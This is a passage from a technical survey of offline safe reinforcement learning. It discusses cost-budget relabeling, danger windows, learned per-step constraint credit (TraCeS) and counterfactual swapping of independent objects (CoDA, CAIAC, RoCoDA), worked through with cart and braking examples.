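Random outcomes cause trouble for the update rule as well. Suppose an action costs nothing now but leads with equal chance to a state where no further cost is necessary or to one where a further cost of 4 is unavoidable. The average is 2, so a budget of 2 allows the action. After bad luck, however, the agent needs 4 and still has 2, and no action is allowed. Brahmanage and Kumar therefore replace the subtraction with

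b′ = V(s′) + (b − Q(s, a))/γ

where V(s′) is the minimum average cost from the next state and Q(s, a) the minimum average cost after the action. Without discounting, the agent in the example gets a budget of 4 after bad luck and 0 after good luck. They prove that a policy that takes only allowed actions then keeps its average cost within the limit, provided that some policy can. When nothing is random, the formula reduces to ordinary subtraction.

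The adjusted budget is unsuitable for labeling individual trajectories, because an unlucky agent can incur a cost of 4 under a limit of 2 without its budget becoming negative. It also depends on learned values, so errors in the critic become errors in the stored data. Subtracting the incurred costs from the limit still gives the true label in a random environment, since it counts only costs that occurred.

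### What the limit may and may not influence

Attaching a new budget to a transition assumes that the same action would have had the same result under that budget. The limit may have influenced which action the agent chose, but not what happened after it. *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning*, by Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), contains this assumption in its formula for the probability of a trajectory:

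p(s₀) · ∏ p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) · π(aₜ | sₜ, ε)

The limit ε appears only in the policy π, so changing it makes some transitions more or less frequent but does not change what follows a given state and action. Yao and colleagues collect data under a few limits and generalize to others by splitting the critic into a part that depends on the state and action and a part that depends on the limit. They report better safety and reward than the methods they compared against, including at limits not used for data collection.

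The assumption fails if the machine responds to the limit. For example, a controller might halve the motor power once a robot has used up its budget. The same command then moves the robot less far, so a transition recorded at full power is wrong for a robot with no budget left. Another problem occurs if the recording software ends each episode as soon as the cost exceeds the limit. The six-step example would end at step 6 under a limit of 2, and nobody could tell whether it would have stayed within a limit of 5.

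When the assumption holds, an off-policy critic can use the relabeled transitions, but a policy that imitates the recorded actions under a new limit can exceed that limit. Suppose 200 recordings from a junction contain 100 detours and 100 shortcuts. The detour always costs 0, while the shortcut costs 0 in 50 recordings and 10 in the other 50. A programmer labels each trajectory with its total cost as the budget and trains a policy to imitate the recorded actions. The recordings with a budget of 0 contain 100 detours and 50 shortcuts, so when asked for zero cost, the policy takes the shortcut a third of the time, and half of those trips exceed the budget. If the user also asks for the shortcut's higher reward, the policy always takes the shortcut. A critic trained on all 200 transitions with a budget of 0 correctly learns that the shortcut exceeds the budget half the time.

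This is the same selection error as with paired regions, because the budget depends on how the trajectory ended. Imitation is also misleading without randomness, because an agent with a generous limit may take a rough track on purpose, and its actions are poor examples for an agent with a tight limit.

### Learning from each trajectory's own total cost

*Constraint-Conditioned Actor-Critic for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Guo, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses a trajectory's total cost as its first budget and treats the budget as the underlying cause of the agent's behavior. The budget before each step is then the cost-to-go, which is the total cost from that step to the end of the trajectory. In the six-step example, the budgets are 3, 3, 3, 2, 2 and 1.

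They relabel by comparing each cost-to-go with a budget drawn from elsewhere in the data. The state and action at step 3 are acceptable under a budget of 3 or more and unsafe under a budget of 2. A classifier learns to predict these labels, and a generative network produces slightly altered states and actions to enlarge the data. Each altered pair gets the label of the original, on the assumption that similar actions in similar states lead to similar numbers of violations. This assumption is often reasonable but fails at the safety boundary. In the braking example, a car that begins to brake 10.1 m from the obstacle stops in time, while one that begins at 9.9 m hits it.

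Finally, they raise the cost critic's predictions for generated pairs that the classifier considers unsafe. This makes the policy more cautious, but the critic no longer estimates the true cost. Because the drawn budgets don't depend on how a particular trajectory ended, the classifier can learn the right proportions of safe and unsafe outcomes. But the cost critic also trains on each recorded transition with the trajectory's own cost-to-go. In the shortcut example, at a budget of 0, it would train only on shortcuts that incurred no cost. The classifier counts a pair as unsafe only if its score is above 0.5, so raising the predictions for unsafe pairs would not reliably correct the critic's prediction for an action that exceeds the budget in 40% of cases.

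Guo and colleagues report that their method adapts to limits not seen in training and to limits that change during an episode. They tested it on simulated robots that run or circle within boundaries. Brahmanage and Kumar later ran the method on 38 tasks, dividing costs by the limit so that anything above 1 is unsafe. It stayed within the limit in seven of eight tasks from the robot simulator Bullet Safety Gym, which were of the kind Guo and colleagues had used. Across 21 tasks from another simulator, several of which require a robot to press buttons or reach goals among hazards, its average cost was 3.18. In nine driving tasks its cost was only 0.07, but it earned essentially no reward. Brahmanage and Kumar's own method had average costs of 0.57, 0.67 and 0.81 in the three groups. Because they ran these tests to compare the earlier method with their own, the results may not show it at its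 best, but they suggest that its success depends heavily on the task.

*Enhancing Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory-Constrained Diffusion Planning*, by Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), relabels the cost-to-go for the Trajectory-Constrained Diffusion Planner, which generates whole sequences of states by gradually turning random noise into a plausible trajectory. The planner aims for a cost at or below the limit, so the six-step recording can serve as an example for a limit of 3, 5 or 10. A method that aims for a cost of exactly 5 could not use the recording for a limit of 5. Zhang and colleagues say the planner earned more reward within the limits than other methods on most tasks, especially in driving, but their three-page abstract gives no figures.

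### Targets that no policy can meet

Some budgets are too small for any policy to meet. In the braking example, no policy can meet a budget of 0 when the car is 8 m from the obstacle. A critic can still learn from this state and budget, because the true label for every action is a violation, but a policy has no successful action to imitate.

Methods that take a target reward as well as a cost limit have a further problem, because the two may be achievable separately but not together. *Constrained Decision Transformer for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2023) describes an early example, a transformer that predicts actions from a target reward, a target cost and the trajectory so far. Suppose a user asks for a reward of 100 at a cost of at most 5, but the best recorded trajectory within that limit earned only 60. During training, the method pairs such requests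 with the actions of the best trajectory that respects the limit, so the transformer learns to miss the reward target rather than exceed the cost limit.

The new targets teach the model which target to give up, but the trajectory did not earn 100, so a critic trained on them as facts would learn wrong values. Guo and colleagues note that such sequence models still do worse when the data lacks the requested combination of targets. According to Zhang and colleagues, the Constrained Decision Transformer needs a hand-tuned reward target for every limit and still violates the constraint in two simple tasks in which a ball runs or circles. Brahmanage and Kumar got similar results, with costs of 1.16 and 1.07 times the limit. Zhang and colleagues avoid absolute reward targets by ranking each trajectory's reward against the rewards of other trajectories that meet the same limit.

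*SaFormer* (2023), by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, instead checks actions before the agent takes them. A transformer proposes several candidate actions given the remaining cost budget, a separate step removes those predicted to be unsafe, and the agent takes whichever of the rest has the highest expected reward.

### Fixed danger windows

Changing the cost limit can change when a trajectory violates it, but does not identify the step that caused the violation. For example, if the costs are 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 1 and the limit is 2, the trajectory exceeds the limit at step 6. But steps 3, 5 and 6 contributed equally, because without any one of them the total cost would have been 2.

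*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton et al., 2016) uses a fixed window for single catastrophes such as crashes. It labels the last k states before a catastrophe as dangerous and trains a classifier to recognize such states. The reinforcement learning algorithm then subtracts a penalty proportional to the classifier's output, so that the agent will turn away before the catastrophe.

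The braking example shows what goes wrong if a user takes "dangerous" to mean infeasible. A driver starts 20 m from the obstacle at 10 m/s, never brakes and crashes after 2 seconds, or 20 steps of 0.1 seconds. The car needs 10 m to stop, so a window covering the last 10 steps happens to begin at the safety boundary. A 15-step window begins 15 m from the obstacle and marks five steps during which the driver could still have stopped. A 5-step window leaves the states between 10 m and 5 m unmarked, although the crash is already unavoidable there.

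The right window depends on speed. A car that travels at speed v and can brake at rate a reaches the boundary v/(2a) seconds before an unbraked crash, which is 5 steps at 5 m/s and 20 steps at 20 m/s. The right window also depends on what the driver did, because a car that brakes fully from 8 m away takes about 11 steps to crash, and all of them are infeasible.

The window's labels are correct if they mean only that this driver crashed within k steps. If half the drivers who pass the 12 m mark at full speed brake in time, a classifier given only the state will learn to predict about a 50% chance of a crash there, even though braking at that point always prevents one.

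### Learning which steps matter

*TraCeS* (Trajectory-based Constraint Estimation for Safety; Low, Gong and Kumar, 2026) replaces the fixed window with a credit for each step, which a network learns from labels for whole trajectories. It assumes that a person or a monitoring program can label a trajectory as acceptable or unacceptable, but that the algorithm is given neither the cost of each step nor the limit. It also assumes that after a violation, no later action can make the trajectory acceptable again.

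The network estimates the probability that a trajectory has not yet violated the constraint, as a product with one factor per step:

P(no violation through step T) = p₁ · p₂ · … · p_T

Each factor lies between 0 and 1. If the estimate drops from 0.96 to 0.48 at one step, that step has a factor of 0.5 and receives much of the blame. Training adjusts the factors until their product matches the accept or reject labels. The network carries a summary of the earlier steps forward, so it can track something like the remaining budget without receiving the costs as input. Labels for the beginning of a trajectory narrow down when the violation happened. If the first 20 steps are acceptable and the first 40 are not, the violation happened between steps 21 and 40.

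The negative logarithm of each factor then serves as an ordinary cost, because taking logarithms turns the product of factors into a sum. If at least 90% of trajectories should be acceptable, the cost limit is −log 0.9, or about 0.105. A trajectory with an estimated probability of 0.5 has a total cost of 0.69, more than six times the limit. Low and colleagues limit the average of this cost, which is stricter than requiring the average probability to be at least 90%. If the estimates are accurate, a policy that stays within the cost limit meets the 90% requirement.

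The TraCeS experiments covered 12 simulated tasks in which a hidden cost with a limit of 25 determined the labels. In all eight tasks of the main comparison, TraCeS kept its average cost within the limit, with averages from 11.3 to 24.1. A simpler network given equally limited information exceeded the limit in five of the eight. TraCeS used between 2,749 and 5,830 labeled trajectories, while the simpler network used 6,000 or 12,000. Staying within the limit reduced the reward in some tasks. With a simulated running robot, TraCeS earned a reward of 2,373, compared with 3,008 for a standard method that knew the true cost. In a small additional study, a person labeled 100 trajectories per training run according to whether the robot fell, and TraCeS again avoided violations more often than the other methods.

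Low and colleagues also compared the learned credits with the hidden costs. The credits usually peaked near the step at which the total crossed the limit, and steps with no hidden cost received less credit than average. In the six-step example with a limit of 2, a perfect estimator would assign all the credit to step 6, because the trajectory was still acceptable after step 5. Steps 3 and 5 would receive none, even though the agent could have prevented the violation at either step. Low and colleagues therefore describe the credits as a useful substitute for the cost, not a recovery of it.

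In the braking example, TraCeS can avoid the main error of the fixed window. States 15 m from the obstacle occur both in crashes and in recordings where the driver stopped, so they are weak evidence of a violation and their factors should stay close to 1. This requires recordings of drivers who stopped. If every driver in the data crashed, the network could attribute the violation to the state at 15 m and still fit the labels.

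The step blamed for the violation then depends on the labels. If people also label initial segments of trajectories, they will label the segment that ends at 8 m acceptable, because the car has not hit anything yet, and the violation will be attributed to the impact. With a single label at the end, a network that attributes the violation to crossing the 10 m mark fits the recordings as well as one that attributes it to the impact. Only the crossing is the safety boundary, and to find it reliably, a critic also needs data on what full braking would have done from each state, from other recordings or model rollouts.

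## Swapping independent objects between recorded transitions

If two carts stay 5 m apart throughout a recording, adding a forbidden region or cost limit to it can't produce an example of them 20 cm apart. But a programmer can create one by combining a recording of cart A at some spot with another of cart B just beyond that spot. Pitis and colleagues call their method for doing this Counterfactual Data Augmentation (CoDA). As in the earlier example of the car and the cyclist, the method has to establish that the two recorded motions could have happened together.

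### Local causal models and masks

In a structural causal model of one time step, an arrow connects one variable to another if changing the first can change the second in at least one state. By this standard, almost everything in a scene influences everything else. For example, two billiard balls at opposite ends of a table are connected because they would collide in some other state.

Pitis and colleagues therefore use a local causal model, which restricts the full model to a set of states and actions and keeps only the arrows that still have an effect inside that set. One of their examples is a robot with two arms. The full model connects the arms because they can touch, but a local model limited to states where the arms are far apart splits into a left half and a right half.

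The mask lists these arrows for a single state and action, with 1 for an influence and 0 for none. Suppose the agent drives cart A, and cart B rolls freely:

| Influence of | Far apart: on A's next state | Far apart: on B's next state | Touching: on A's next state | Touching: on B's next state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's present state | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B's present state | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The command to A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

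When the carts are far apart, the 1s in the table link cart A and its command into one group, called a connected component, and leave cart B in another. While the carts touch, A pushes B and B slows A, so there is only one component and nothing to swap.

Objects can also share a component without touching. If one conveyor belt carries both carts, the belt's motor affects both next positions, even when the carts are at opposite ends. In the thesis *Robust Machine Learning by Transforming and Augmenting Imperfect Training Data*, Creager (2023), one of CoDA's inventors, lists such overlapping influences among the cases that CoDA cannot handle.

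### The steps of a swap

CoDA makes a new transition as follows:

1. Draw two recorded transitions and compute a mask for each.
2. Find the components of each mask, and list the objects or groups of objects that are separate from the rest in both transitions.
3. Pick one entry from this list at random. Copy its present state, its next state and any action that belongs to it from the second transition into the first.
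4. Compute a new mask for the combined state and action.
5. Keep the transition if the copied part is still separate from the rest. Otherwise discard it.

The last two steps are necessary because combining two harmless recordings can produce an impossible transition. Suppose cart A is alone at one end of a hall in the first recording, and cart B is alone at the same end in the second. Both masks mark the carts as independent, but combining the recordings puts them in the same place. Without the new mask, the data would show one cart rolling through the other.

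The mask can come from a simulator, a handwritten rule or a trained network, and the method is only as reliable as its mask.

If n recorded transitions all split into the same m components, each component can come from any of the n transitions, which gives up to nᵐ combinations. With two carts and 1,000 transitions, that is a million. Pitis and colleagues give an example with four moving shapes and 2,000 transitions, of which 80% involve no collision. This gives 1,600⁴, or about 6.5 trillion, possible combinations. The actual number is lower because the final check discards some. As with relabeling, the combinations add no new motion for any single object.

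### The icy room

Two masks that show independence are not quite enough to justify a swap, because the two recordings may come from situations that follow different rules. Proposition 1 of the CoDA paper states what else must hold. Let L₁ and L₂ be two sets of states and actions. Two components are independent in the union of L₁ and L₂ if and only if

- they are independent in L₁ and also in L₂, and
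- each component has the same mechanism in L₁ as in L₂.

Pitis and colleagues illustrate why the second condition matters with an example of two rooms, one of which is icy. The floor is the same throughout each room, so it explains none of the differences in how things move there, and a mask for that room shows no influence of the floor on a cart, even though the difference in floors between the rooms does affect how the cart moves.

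Suppose a cart braking from 2 m/s slows to 1.6 m/s in one step on a dry floor but only to 1.95 m/s on ice. If the state represents the floor separately, a swap can copy "icy" into the dry recording without changing the cart's motion. In the new transition, the cart slows to 1.6 m/s on ice, so a safety critic trained on it will underestimate the danger of ice.

The proof of the proposition is by contradiction. If B influenced A somewhere in the union, two situations that differ only in B would lead to different next states for A under the same noise. They can't both be in L₁ or both in L₂, because A is independent of B within each set. If one is in each, everything A depends on is the same in both, so the same mechanism must produce the same next state for A.

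CoDA's algorithm compares only the masks and does not test whether the mechanisms match. Pitis and colleagues assume they match and report that this assumption was reasonable in their experiments. A programmer can be more careful by swapping only between recordings from the same floor, with the same load and vehicle settings.

### Bouncing shapes, Pong and pucks

Pitis and colleagues tested CoDA on three kinds of task, all measuring how well an agent learned to earn reward. In the first, four shapes moved and collided on a flat canvas, and the agent had to move one to four of them to target positions. Swaps enlarged the replay buffer about eightfold. The agent learned fastest with correct masks from the simulator. Masks from a trained network helped less, but still gave a clear early advantage over training without swapped data. The agent did poorly when the same network generated data directly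 by predicting next states.

They also used the shapes to test whether the masks mattered. A network trained to predict motion from 2,000 transitions soon overfitted, getting worse on new data as training went on. Adding 35,000 swapped transitions with correct masks prevented this. Swapping shapes without regard to collisions helped only slightly, and the network still overfitted.

The second task was the video game Pong, whose state consists of two paddles and a ball. The agent learned offline from recordings of a trained player with some random noise in its actions. The table gives the average success score over ten runs. The model data came from a set of seven networks that predicted next states.

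| Recorded transitions | Recordings only | With model data, 1:1 | With swaps, 1:1 | With swaps, 1:3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000 | 13.2 | 18.5 | 43.8 | 40.9 |
| 50,000 | 22.8 | 36.6 | 66.6 | 64.4 |
| 100,000 | 63.0 | 66.4 | 77.8 | 82.7 |
| 250,000 | 78.2 | 77.9 | 85.0 | 87.8 |

The swaps helped roughly as much as doubling the recorded data. With 50,000 recorded transitions and as many swapped ones, the agent did slightly better than with 100,000 recorded transitions. The benefit shrank as the amount of recorded data grew. In Pong, too, the network that supplied the masks predicted next states poorly, and using its predictions lowered the score at 250,000 transitions from 78.2 to 44.2. A network can therefore identify which objects affect each other without being accurate enough to predict where they will go.

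CoDA does not swap objects while they interact, so the ball's bounces off a paddle had to come from the recordings or from the model data. This was not much of a handicap in Pong, where a competent player hits the ball often, but safety recordings contain very few collisions.

In the third group of tasks, a simulated robot arm pushed a block to a target or slid two pucks to their targets. Adding swaps to hindsight experience replay let the agent learn about twice as fast. The mask was a handwritten rule that treated objects as independent if they were more than 10 cm apart. The pucks were 5 cm across, so the rule was fairly cautious. Pitis and colleagues explain that such a rule must rarely treat interacting objects as independent, whereas missing some independent pairs only reduces the amount of new data. They also suggest that a better mask would account for velocity.

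For the pushing task, they had to remove the block's position relative to the gripper from the state. Such a feature describes two objects, so it becomes false when a swap replaces one of them. In traffic data, the programmer would also have to remove the distance to the car ahead, or recompute it after each swap.

### Later results

Creager reports a later test in which swapping produced useful states that were missing from the recordings. An agent had to cross a square arena from the bottom left to the top right, but the recordings only showed movement from left to right and from bottom to top, and none of it passed through the middle. Horizontal and vertical movement are independent in most of the arena, so a swap can combine them into diagonal movement. With one standard offline algorithm, the agent took an average of 40.0 steps after training on the recordings alone and 21.4 after training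 on swapped data.

Results with learned masks were much worse in more complicated scenes. Armengol Urpí, Bagatella and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Action Influence Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation*, trained a robot arm on recordings from a simulated kitchen and tested it with the kitchen objects in unfamiliar arrangements. CoDA with a learned mask succeeded in 18% of attempts to move the kettle and 7% of attempts to open the microwave, compared with 7% and 1% without augmentation. Their method, CAIAC, succeeded in 81% of attempts with the kettle and 75% with the microwave. When the arm pushed two blocks, CoDA with a learned mask did worse than no augmentation. They point out that the good earlier result in this environment relied on the handwritten distance rule.

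CAIAC swaps only objects that the robot's action does not influence, and it assumes that objects rarely influence each other. It also skips the final mask on the new combination, because a learned measure of influence is error-prone in unfamiliar states. Armengol Urpí and colleagues accept that a small fraction of the new transitions may be impossible. That is reasonable in a kitchen, where a kettle has little effect on a cupboard, but it would be a poor choice for collision data, because the impossible transitions would mostly be those in which two objects are close together.

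*Causal Information Prioritization for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead varies the parts of the state that have no learned causal link to the reward. A safety critic would need a different criterion, because a parked cart may have no effect on the reward and still stop a robot that runs into it.

### Two carts and a safety margin

None of these experiments trained a safety critic, so the consequences for violations have to come from analysis. The calculations below use two carts and are not experimental results. The gap is the distance between the carts' nearest points, and the mask treats them as independent if the gap is more than 0.10 m. Each step lasts 0.1 s.

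Suppose the rule is that the carts must stay at least 0.30 m apart. In one recording, the front of cart A is at 1.00 m and moves forward at 0.5 m/s, with cart B far away. In another, cart B is parked with its rear end at 1.20 m, and cart A is far away. Neither recording contains a violation. Swapping the parked cart B into the first recording leaves a gap of 0.20 m at the start of the step and 0.15 m at the end. The carts never touch, so both would have moved as recorded, provided that nobody steering either cart would have reacted to the other. The new transition is a valid unsafe example with a cost of 1.

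Swapping can produce many such examples. If the recordings spread each cart's position evenly over a 20 m aisle, about 2% of all combinations have a gap between 0.10 m and 0.30 m. A programmer could make roughly 20,000 examples of violations from 1,000 transitions without a violation, though many would be very similar.

This works because the carts break the rule while they are still too far apart to affect each other. If the required gap were only 0.08 m, the mask would reject every starting state that breaks the rule.

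The same happens if the violation is contact itself. Every starting state in which the carts touch fails the independence test, so a critic cannot learn from swapped transitions whether the carts bounce apart, tip over or get stuck. That information has to come from real collisions or a model of the physics. Creager notes more generally that CoDA only interpolates between recorded data and is unlikely to help where a crucial region contains none.

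### Collisions within a single step

The distance rule uses the carts' positions at the start of the step, but the carts can collide before the step ends. Carts 0.12 m apart pass the test, but if the gap closes at 2 m/s, it shrinks by 0.20 m in 0.1 s, and the recorded next states put one cart 0.08 m inside the other. In reality, the carts would touch after 0.06 s and then move in a way that neither recording shows.

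The remedy follows from the arithmetic. If the gap is g at the start, the closing speed is at most v and the step lasts Δt, then the gap at the end is at least g − v·Δt. It stays above zero if

g > v·Δt

The independence distance must therefore exceed the greatest closing speed multiplied by the time step. For carts that approach each other at up to 2 m/s, that product is 0.20 m, twice the distance in the original rule. If the carts affect each other before they touch, for example through magnetic bumpers, the programmer has to add the range of that effect.

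With a required gap of 0.30 m, the larger independence distance means that only starting gaps between 0.20 m and 0.30 m now give valid unsafe examples. At a closing speed of 4 m/s, the independence distance would have to be 0.40 m, so no accepted swap could start in violation of the rule. Recording twice as often would bring the distance back to 0.20 m.

A more precise rule uses the closing speed of each particular pair, as in the velocity-dependent mask that Pitis and colleagues suggest. It has to allow for acceleration during the step:

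g > v·Δt + ½·a·Δt²

Here v is the closing speed at the start and a is the fastest rate at which it can increase. For the parked cart and the one approaching it at 0.5 m/s, with a = 4 m/s², the required gap is 0.07 m, so the example with a 0.20 m gap is still valid.

Keeping the 0.10 m rule and discarding every swap in which the carts overlap at the end introduces a selection error. Suppose cart B is parked 0.12 m ahead of cart A, and a command moves cart A forward by 0.20 m in half of the recordings but by only 0.05 m in the other half, because the wheels slip. Discarding the overlaps leaves only the transitions in which the wheels slipped, so the critic would learn that the command is harmless, although it causes a collision half the time. The mask in the original algorithm avoids this error because it depends only on the starting state and the action, not on the outcome. Pitis and colleagues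 warn that some ways of prioritizing samples can make independent mechanisms appear dependent.

### Using the overlaps as collisions

A programmer can instead keep the overlapping transitions and label them as collisions. Carts that affect each other only by touching move as recorded until they make contact, so carts that overlap would have collided. As with a solid obstacle added to a recording, the programmer then has to end the transition at the moment of contact and give it a cost of 1. CoDA doesn't do this, and would either reject the transition or store it with the false next state.

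Without these collisions, a critic for contact can rate dangerous states as safe, even when swapping provides those states. Suppose cart A is 0.25 m from the parked cart B and moves at 2 m/s. With a braking rate of 5 m/s² it needs 0.40 m to stop, so the state is infeasible. The swap still passes the test because the starting gap is above 0.20 m. If cart A does not brake, the step ends at a gap of 0.05 m with a cost of 0. That gap is too small for another swap to start from, so the swapped data stop one step before the collision. Unless the recordings contain a real collision from a similar state, the critic is never trained on a cost of 1, and the recursion cannot propagate that cost back to the state at 0.25 m.

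As with added forbidden regions, the program has to test the whole path, not just the recorded positions. Two 0.4 m long carts that start 0.12 m apart can pass completely through each other within one step if their closing speed is above 9.2 m/s.

### Labeling the new state

After a swap, the programmer needs a function that computes the cost from the new state, such as "1 if the gap is less than 0.30 m, otherwise 0". Copying either recorded label would be wrong in the example with the 0.20 m gap, because both recorded costs are 0 and the correct new cost is 1. The function also needs the shapes of the carts as well as their positions. If the recorded cost came from a bump sensor or from a supervisor who pressed a stop button, no such function exists, and someone has to write one.

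Pitis and colleagues had the same problem with rewards. They used the true reward function for the bouncing shapes, and for Pong they trained a network on the recordings to predict the reward. The Pong network could learn this because the recordings included points won and lost. A network trained to predict costs from recordings without violations would have only the label 0 to learn from, and it would most likely label the 0.20 m gap as safe.

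The label also applies only to the new transition, not to what happens later. In Creager's billiards example, two balls that are far apart do not affect each other's next position, but a later collision between them may decide the game, so predicting the outcome well requires considering both. Likewise, the risk that a critic assigned to cart A in its original recording is wrong once cart B is in front of it. The critic has to compute a new estimate for the combined next state. For a longer swapped sequence, the programmer has to repeat the independence test at every step and cut the sequence where it fails.

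### Too many scenes without interaction

CoDA accepts only transitions in which the swapped objects do not interact, so each batch of swaps lowers the share of interactions in the training data. Suppose 500 of 10,000 recorded transitions (5%) involve contact between the carts. If swaps enlarge the data eightfold, as in the experiment with the bouncing shapes, those 500 make up only about 0.6% of the total.

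This makes no label false, and the proportions of outcomes for a given state and action can still be correct. But a network with limited capacity fits common situations better than rare ones, and the rare ones matter most for a critic that predicts contact. Pitis and colleagues acknowledge the bias and control it by limiting the ratio of swapped to recorded data, for instance to at most 3:1 in the pushing and sliding tasks. Their agents performed reasonably well with large proportions of swapped data, although in Pong a ratio of 5:1 gave slightly lower scores than 3:1. Those agents were learning to earn reward, so the results provide little evidence about how much swapped data is acceptable for a critic whose few real collisions are in the part of the data whose share shrinks.

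## Deciding whether two objects influence each other

The ways of obtaining a mask for a swap differ in the information they need:

| Source of the mask | What it needs | What it decides from |
|---|---|---|
| Distance rule | Positions, sizes and top speeds | The gap between the objects |
| Attention weights | A transformer that predicts next states | How much the network draws on each object |
| Causal action influence | A model of next states and recordings of varied actions | How much the agent's action could change an object's next state |
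| Task phases | A hand-drawn causal graph for each phase | The current phase |
| Removal test | A model that can predict with objects missing | Whether removing one object changes the prediction for another |

Distance rules are hard to outperform when positions are accurate and objects affect each other only by touching. Armengol Urpí and colleagues even used one to grade learned masks, assuming that a robot arm cannot influence a block more than 7 cm away. But a distance rule misses influences that don't depend on distance, such as a shared conveyor belt or brake lights that make a driver far behind slow down. It also treats two carts as influencing each other when they are 5 cm apart on opposite sides of a wall.

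### Attention weights

The learned masks in the CoDA experiments come from a transformer that predicts the next state of every object. In each layer, attention weights determine how much the network draws on one object when it updates its representation of another. Pitis and colleagues multiply the attention matrices of all layers to get one number for each pair of objects, and they count an influence wherever that number exceeds a threshold.

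Training rewards this network for accurate predictions, even if it attends to the wrong objects. If a cabinet is open in every recording in which the robot moves the microwave, the network can use the cabinet to predict the microwave without losing accuracy. In a task with two blocks, Armengol Urpí and colleagues could not even tell from the weights that an object's present state affects its own next state. The results also varied widely between ten trained networks, so it was hard to find one threshold that suited them all.

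### Causal action influence

Causal action influence is a score for how much an agent's choice of action matters to one object in the present state. Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius (2021), in *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, define it as the mutual information between the action A and the object's next state S′ⱼ, given the present state s:

Cⱼ(s) = I(S′ⱼ; A | S = s) = Eₐ[ D( p(s′ⱼ | s, a) ‖ p(s′ⱼ | s) ) ]

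Here p(s′ⱼ | s, a) is the prediction of the object's next state given the current state and the action, and p(s′ⱼ | s) is the prediction given the current state alone. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 if the two predictions are the same and is larger the more they differ. The score is the average of D over actions, so it is 0 exactly when the action makes no difference to the object.

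Suppose cart A stands next to cart B, and half of the possible commands push B forward by 10 cm while the others leave it in place. If the two outcomes are easy to tell apart, the score is log 2, or about 0.69. If only 1% of the commands push B, the score is about 0.06, and if none do, it is 0.

Nobody knows the true probabilities, so Seitzer and colleagues estimate the score in four steps:

1. Train a network to predict a mean and a variance for the object's next state, given the state and the action. This treats each prediction as a bell curve.
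2. For the state in question, draw 64 actions at random from all possible actions and predict the next state for each.
3. Average the 64 bell curves to get the prediction without knowledge of the action.
4. Compute the divergence of each curve from this average, and take the mean.

The method samples actions uniformly because the behavior policy may have avoided some of them. Seitzer and colleagues prove that if the object's next state depends on the action under one policy, it does so under every policy that gives all actions a nonzero probability. Uniform sampling can therefore be used to determine whether there is any influence, whichever policy collected the data.

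The network still has to predict the results of actions that the behavior policy rarely took. For their kitchen experiments, Armengol Urpí and colleagues added as much data from random actions as the original recordings contained, because the expert demonstrations might have included too few random actions. Such data is easy to collect in a simulator, but operators of a real machine try to prevent random actions close to an obstacle.

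Sampling can also miss a rare but dangerous action. If 1% of the commands make cart A hit cart B, the chance that 64 random commands include none of these is 0.99⁶⁴, or about 53%. The estimate would then be 0 even though a collision is possible. More samples reduce this problem, but only if the network predicts the collision correctly.

Seitzer and colleagues tested causal action influence on a simulated arm that picks up an object. They measured the area under the ROC curve, the probability that a state with influence scores higher than one without, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. Causal action influence reached 0.97, compared with 0.79 for the simulator's contact signal and 0.46 for attention weights. The reference labels came from an estimate of how far the arm could move in one step, so the test mainly shows that the network had learned the arm's reach.

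The causal action influence score depends on the state, not on the action the agent took. An arm that is close to a block but moves away from it still counts as influencing the block, since a different action would have pushed it. For safety data, this is cautious but discards usable data. If cart A could reach cart B within a step but brakes instead, the score would reject the transition, even though the recorded motions of both carts are valid together and the transition is a useful near-violation.

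### CAIAC

CAIAC (Armengol Urpí et al.) computes this score for every object in every recorded state and treats objects with a score at or below a threshold θ as unaffected by the action. It replaces an unaffected object with the same object from another recording, provided it was unaffected there too. For sequences of several steps, the object must be unaffected at every step.

This gives only the part of the mask that concerns the action. If the agent drives cart A while carts B and C roll freely, CAIAC never checks whether B and C influence each other, so a swap can put both in the same place.

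In a small kitchen test, the cabinet was always open in recordings of the microwave task and always closed in recordings of the kettle task. When the robot had to open the microwave with the cabinet closed, CAIAC did as well as in the familiar arrangement, CoDA with attention weights succeeded about 20% of the time, and training without augmentation failed. When the test included all the kitchen tasks, the large gains reported earlier for the kettle and microwave did not extend to the other objects. CAIAC succeeded in 13% of attempts with a burner, 14% with a sliding cabinet, 1% with a light switch and none with a hinged cabinet. The recordings rarely or never showed the robot starting with these objects, and swapping cannot add arm movements that are missing from the recordings.

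Two more tasks used blocks on a table. In the first, four cubes always stood in a line in the recordings but were scattered in the test. CAIAC succeeded far more often than CoDA, no augmentation or RSC, a method that alters states by a heuristic and predicts what follows. In the second, the arm pushed two cubes. CAIAC made little difference with all 20,000 recorded episodes but clearly helped with a fifth of them. Generating data with a learned dynamics model worked even better in this task, but it worked poorly with the four cubes, where the model would have had to predict arrangements unlike any in the recordings.

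Armengol Urpí and colleagues tried several values of θ with ten trained networks and kept the one with the best average task performance. They chose 0.05 for pushing, 0.2 for the kitchen and 2.0 for lifting, so a threshold from one task cannot simply be reused in another. Good task performance also does not show that a mask includes the collisions that matter to a safety critic.

### Task phases

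*RoCoDA* (Ameperosa, Collins and colleagues, 2024) divides a robot demonstration into causal phases, so it doesn't need to score individual states. A new phase begins whenever the gripper opens or closes. For each phase, a person draws a causal graph that shows which objects depend on each other. While a robot carries a cup, for example, the cup and the arm form one group, and a bowl elsewhere on the table is separate. RoCoDA takes the state of each separate group from another demonstration in the same phase. If there are two arms, each has its own graph, and RoCoDA treats one object as influencing another if either graph shows that influence.

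Using phases requires no training and little data, and Ameperosa and colleagues report improvements over other augmentation methods in five manipulation tasks. But a phase lasts for many steps, and an object can be independent for most of them but not all. For example, the gripper stays closed while the arm carries a pan across the table, even when the pan knocks over a glass. RoCoDA is also a method for imitation learning, so it treats an object as irrelevant if the object should not change the action. A safety critic also has to account for objects unrelated to the task, because the robot can hit them.

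In a related step, RoCoDA moves an object, adjusts the arm's movements to match, and discards every attempt that fails. Discarding failures makes sense for demonstrations, but they might have been the most useful examples for training a critic.

### Removing an object

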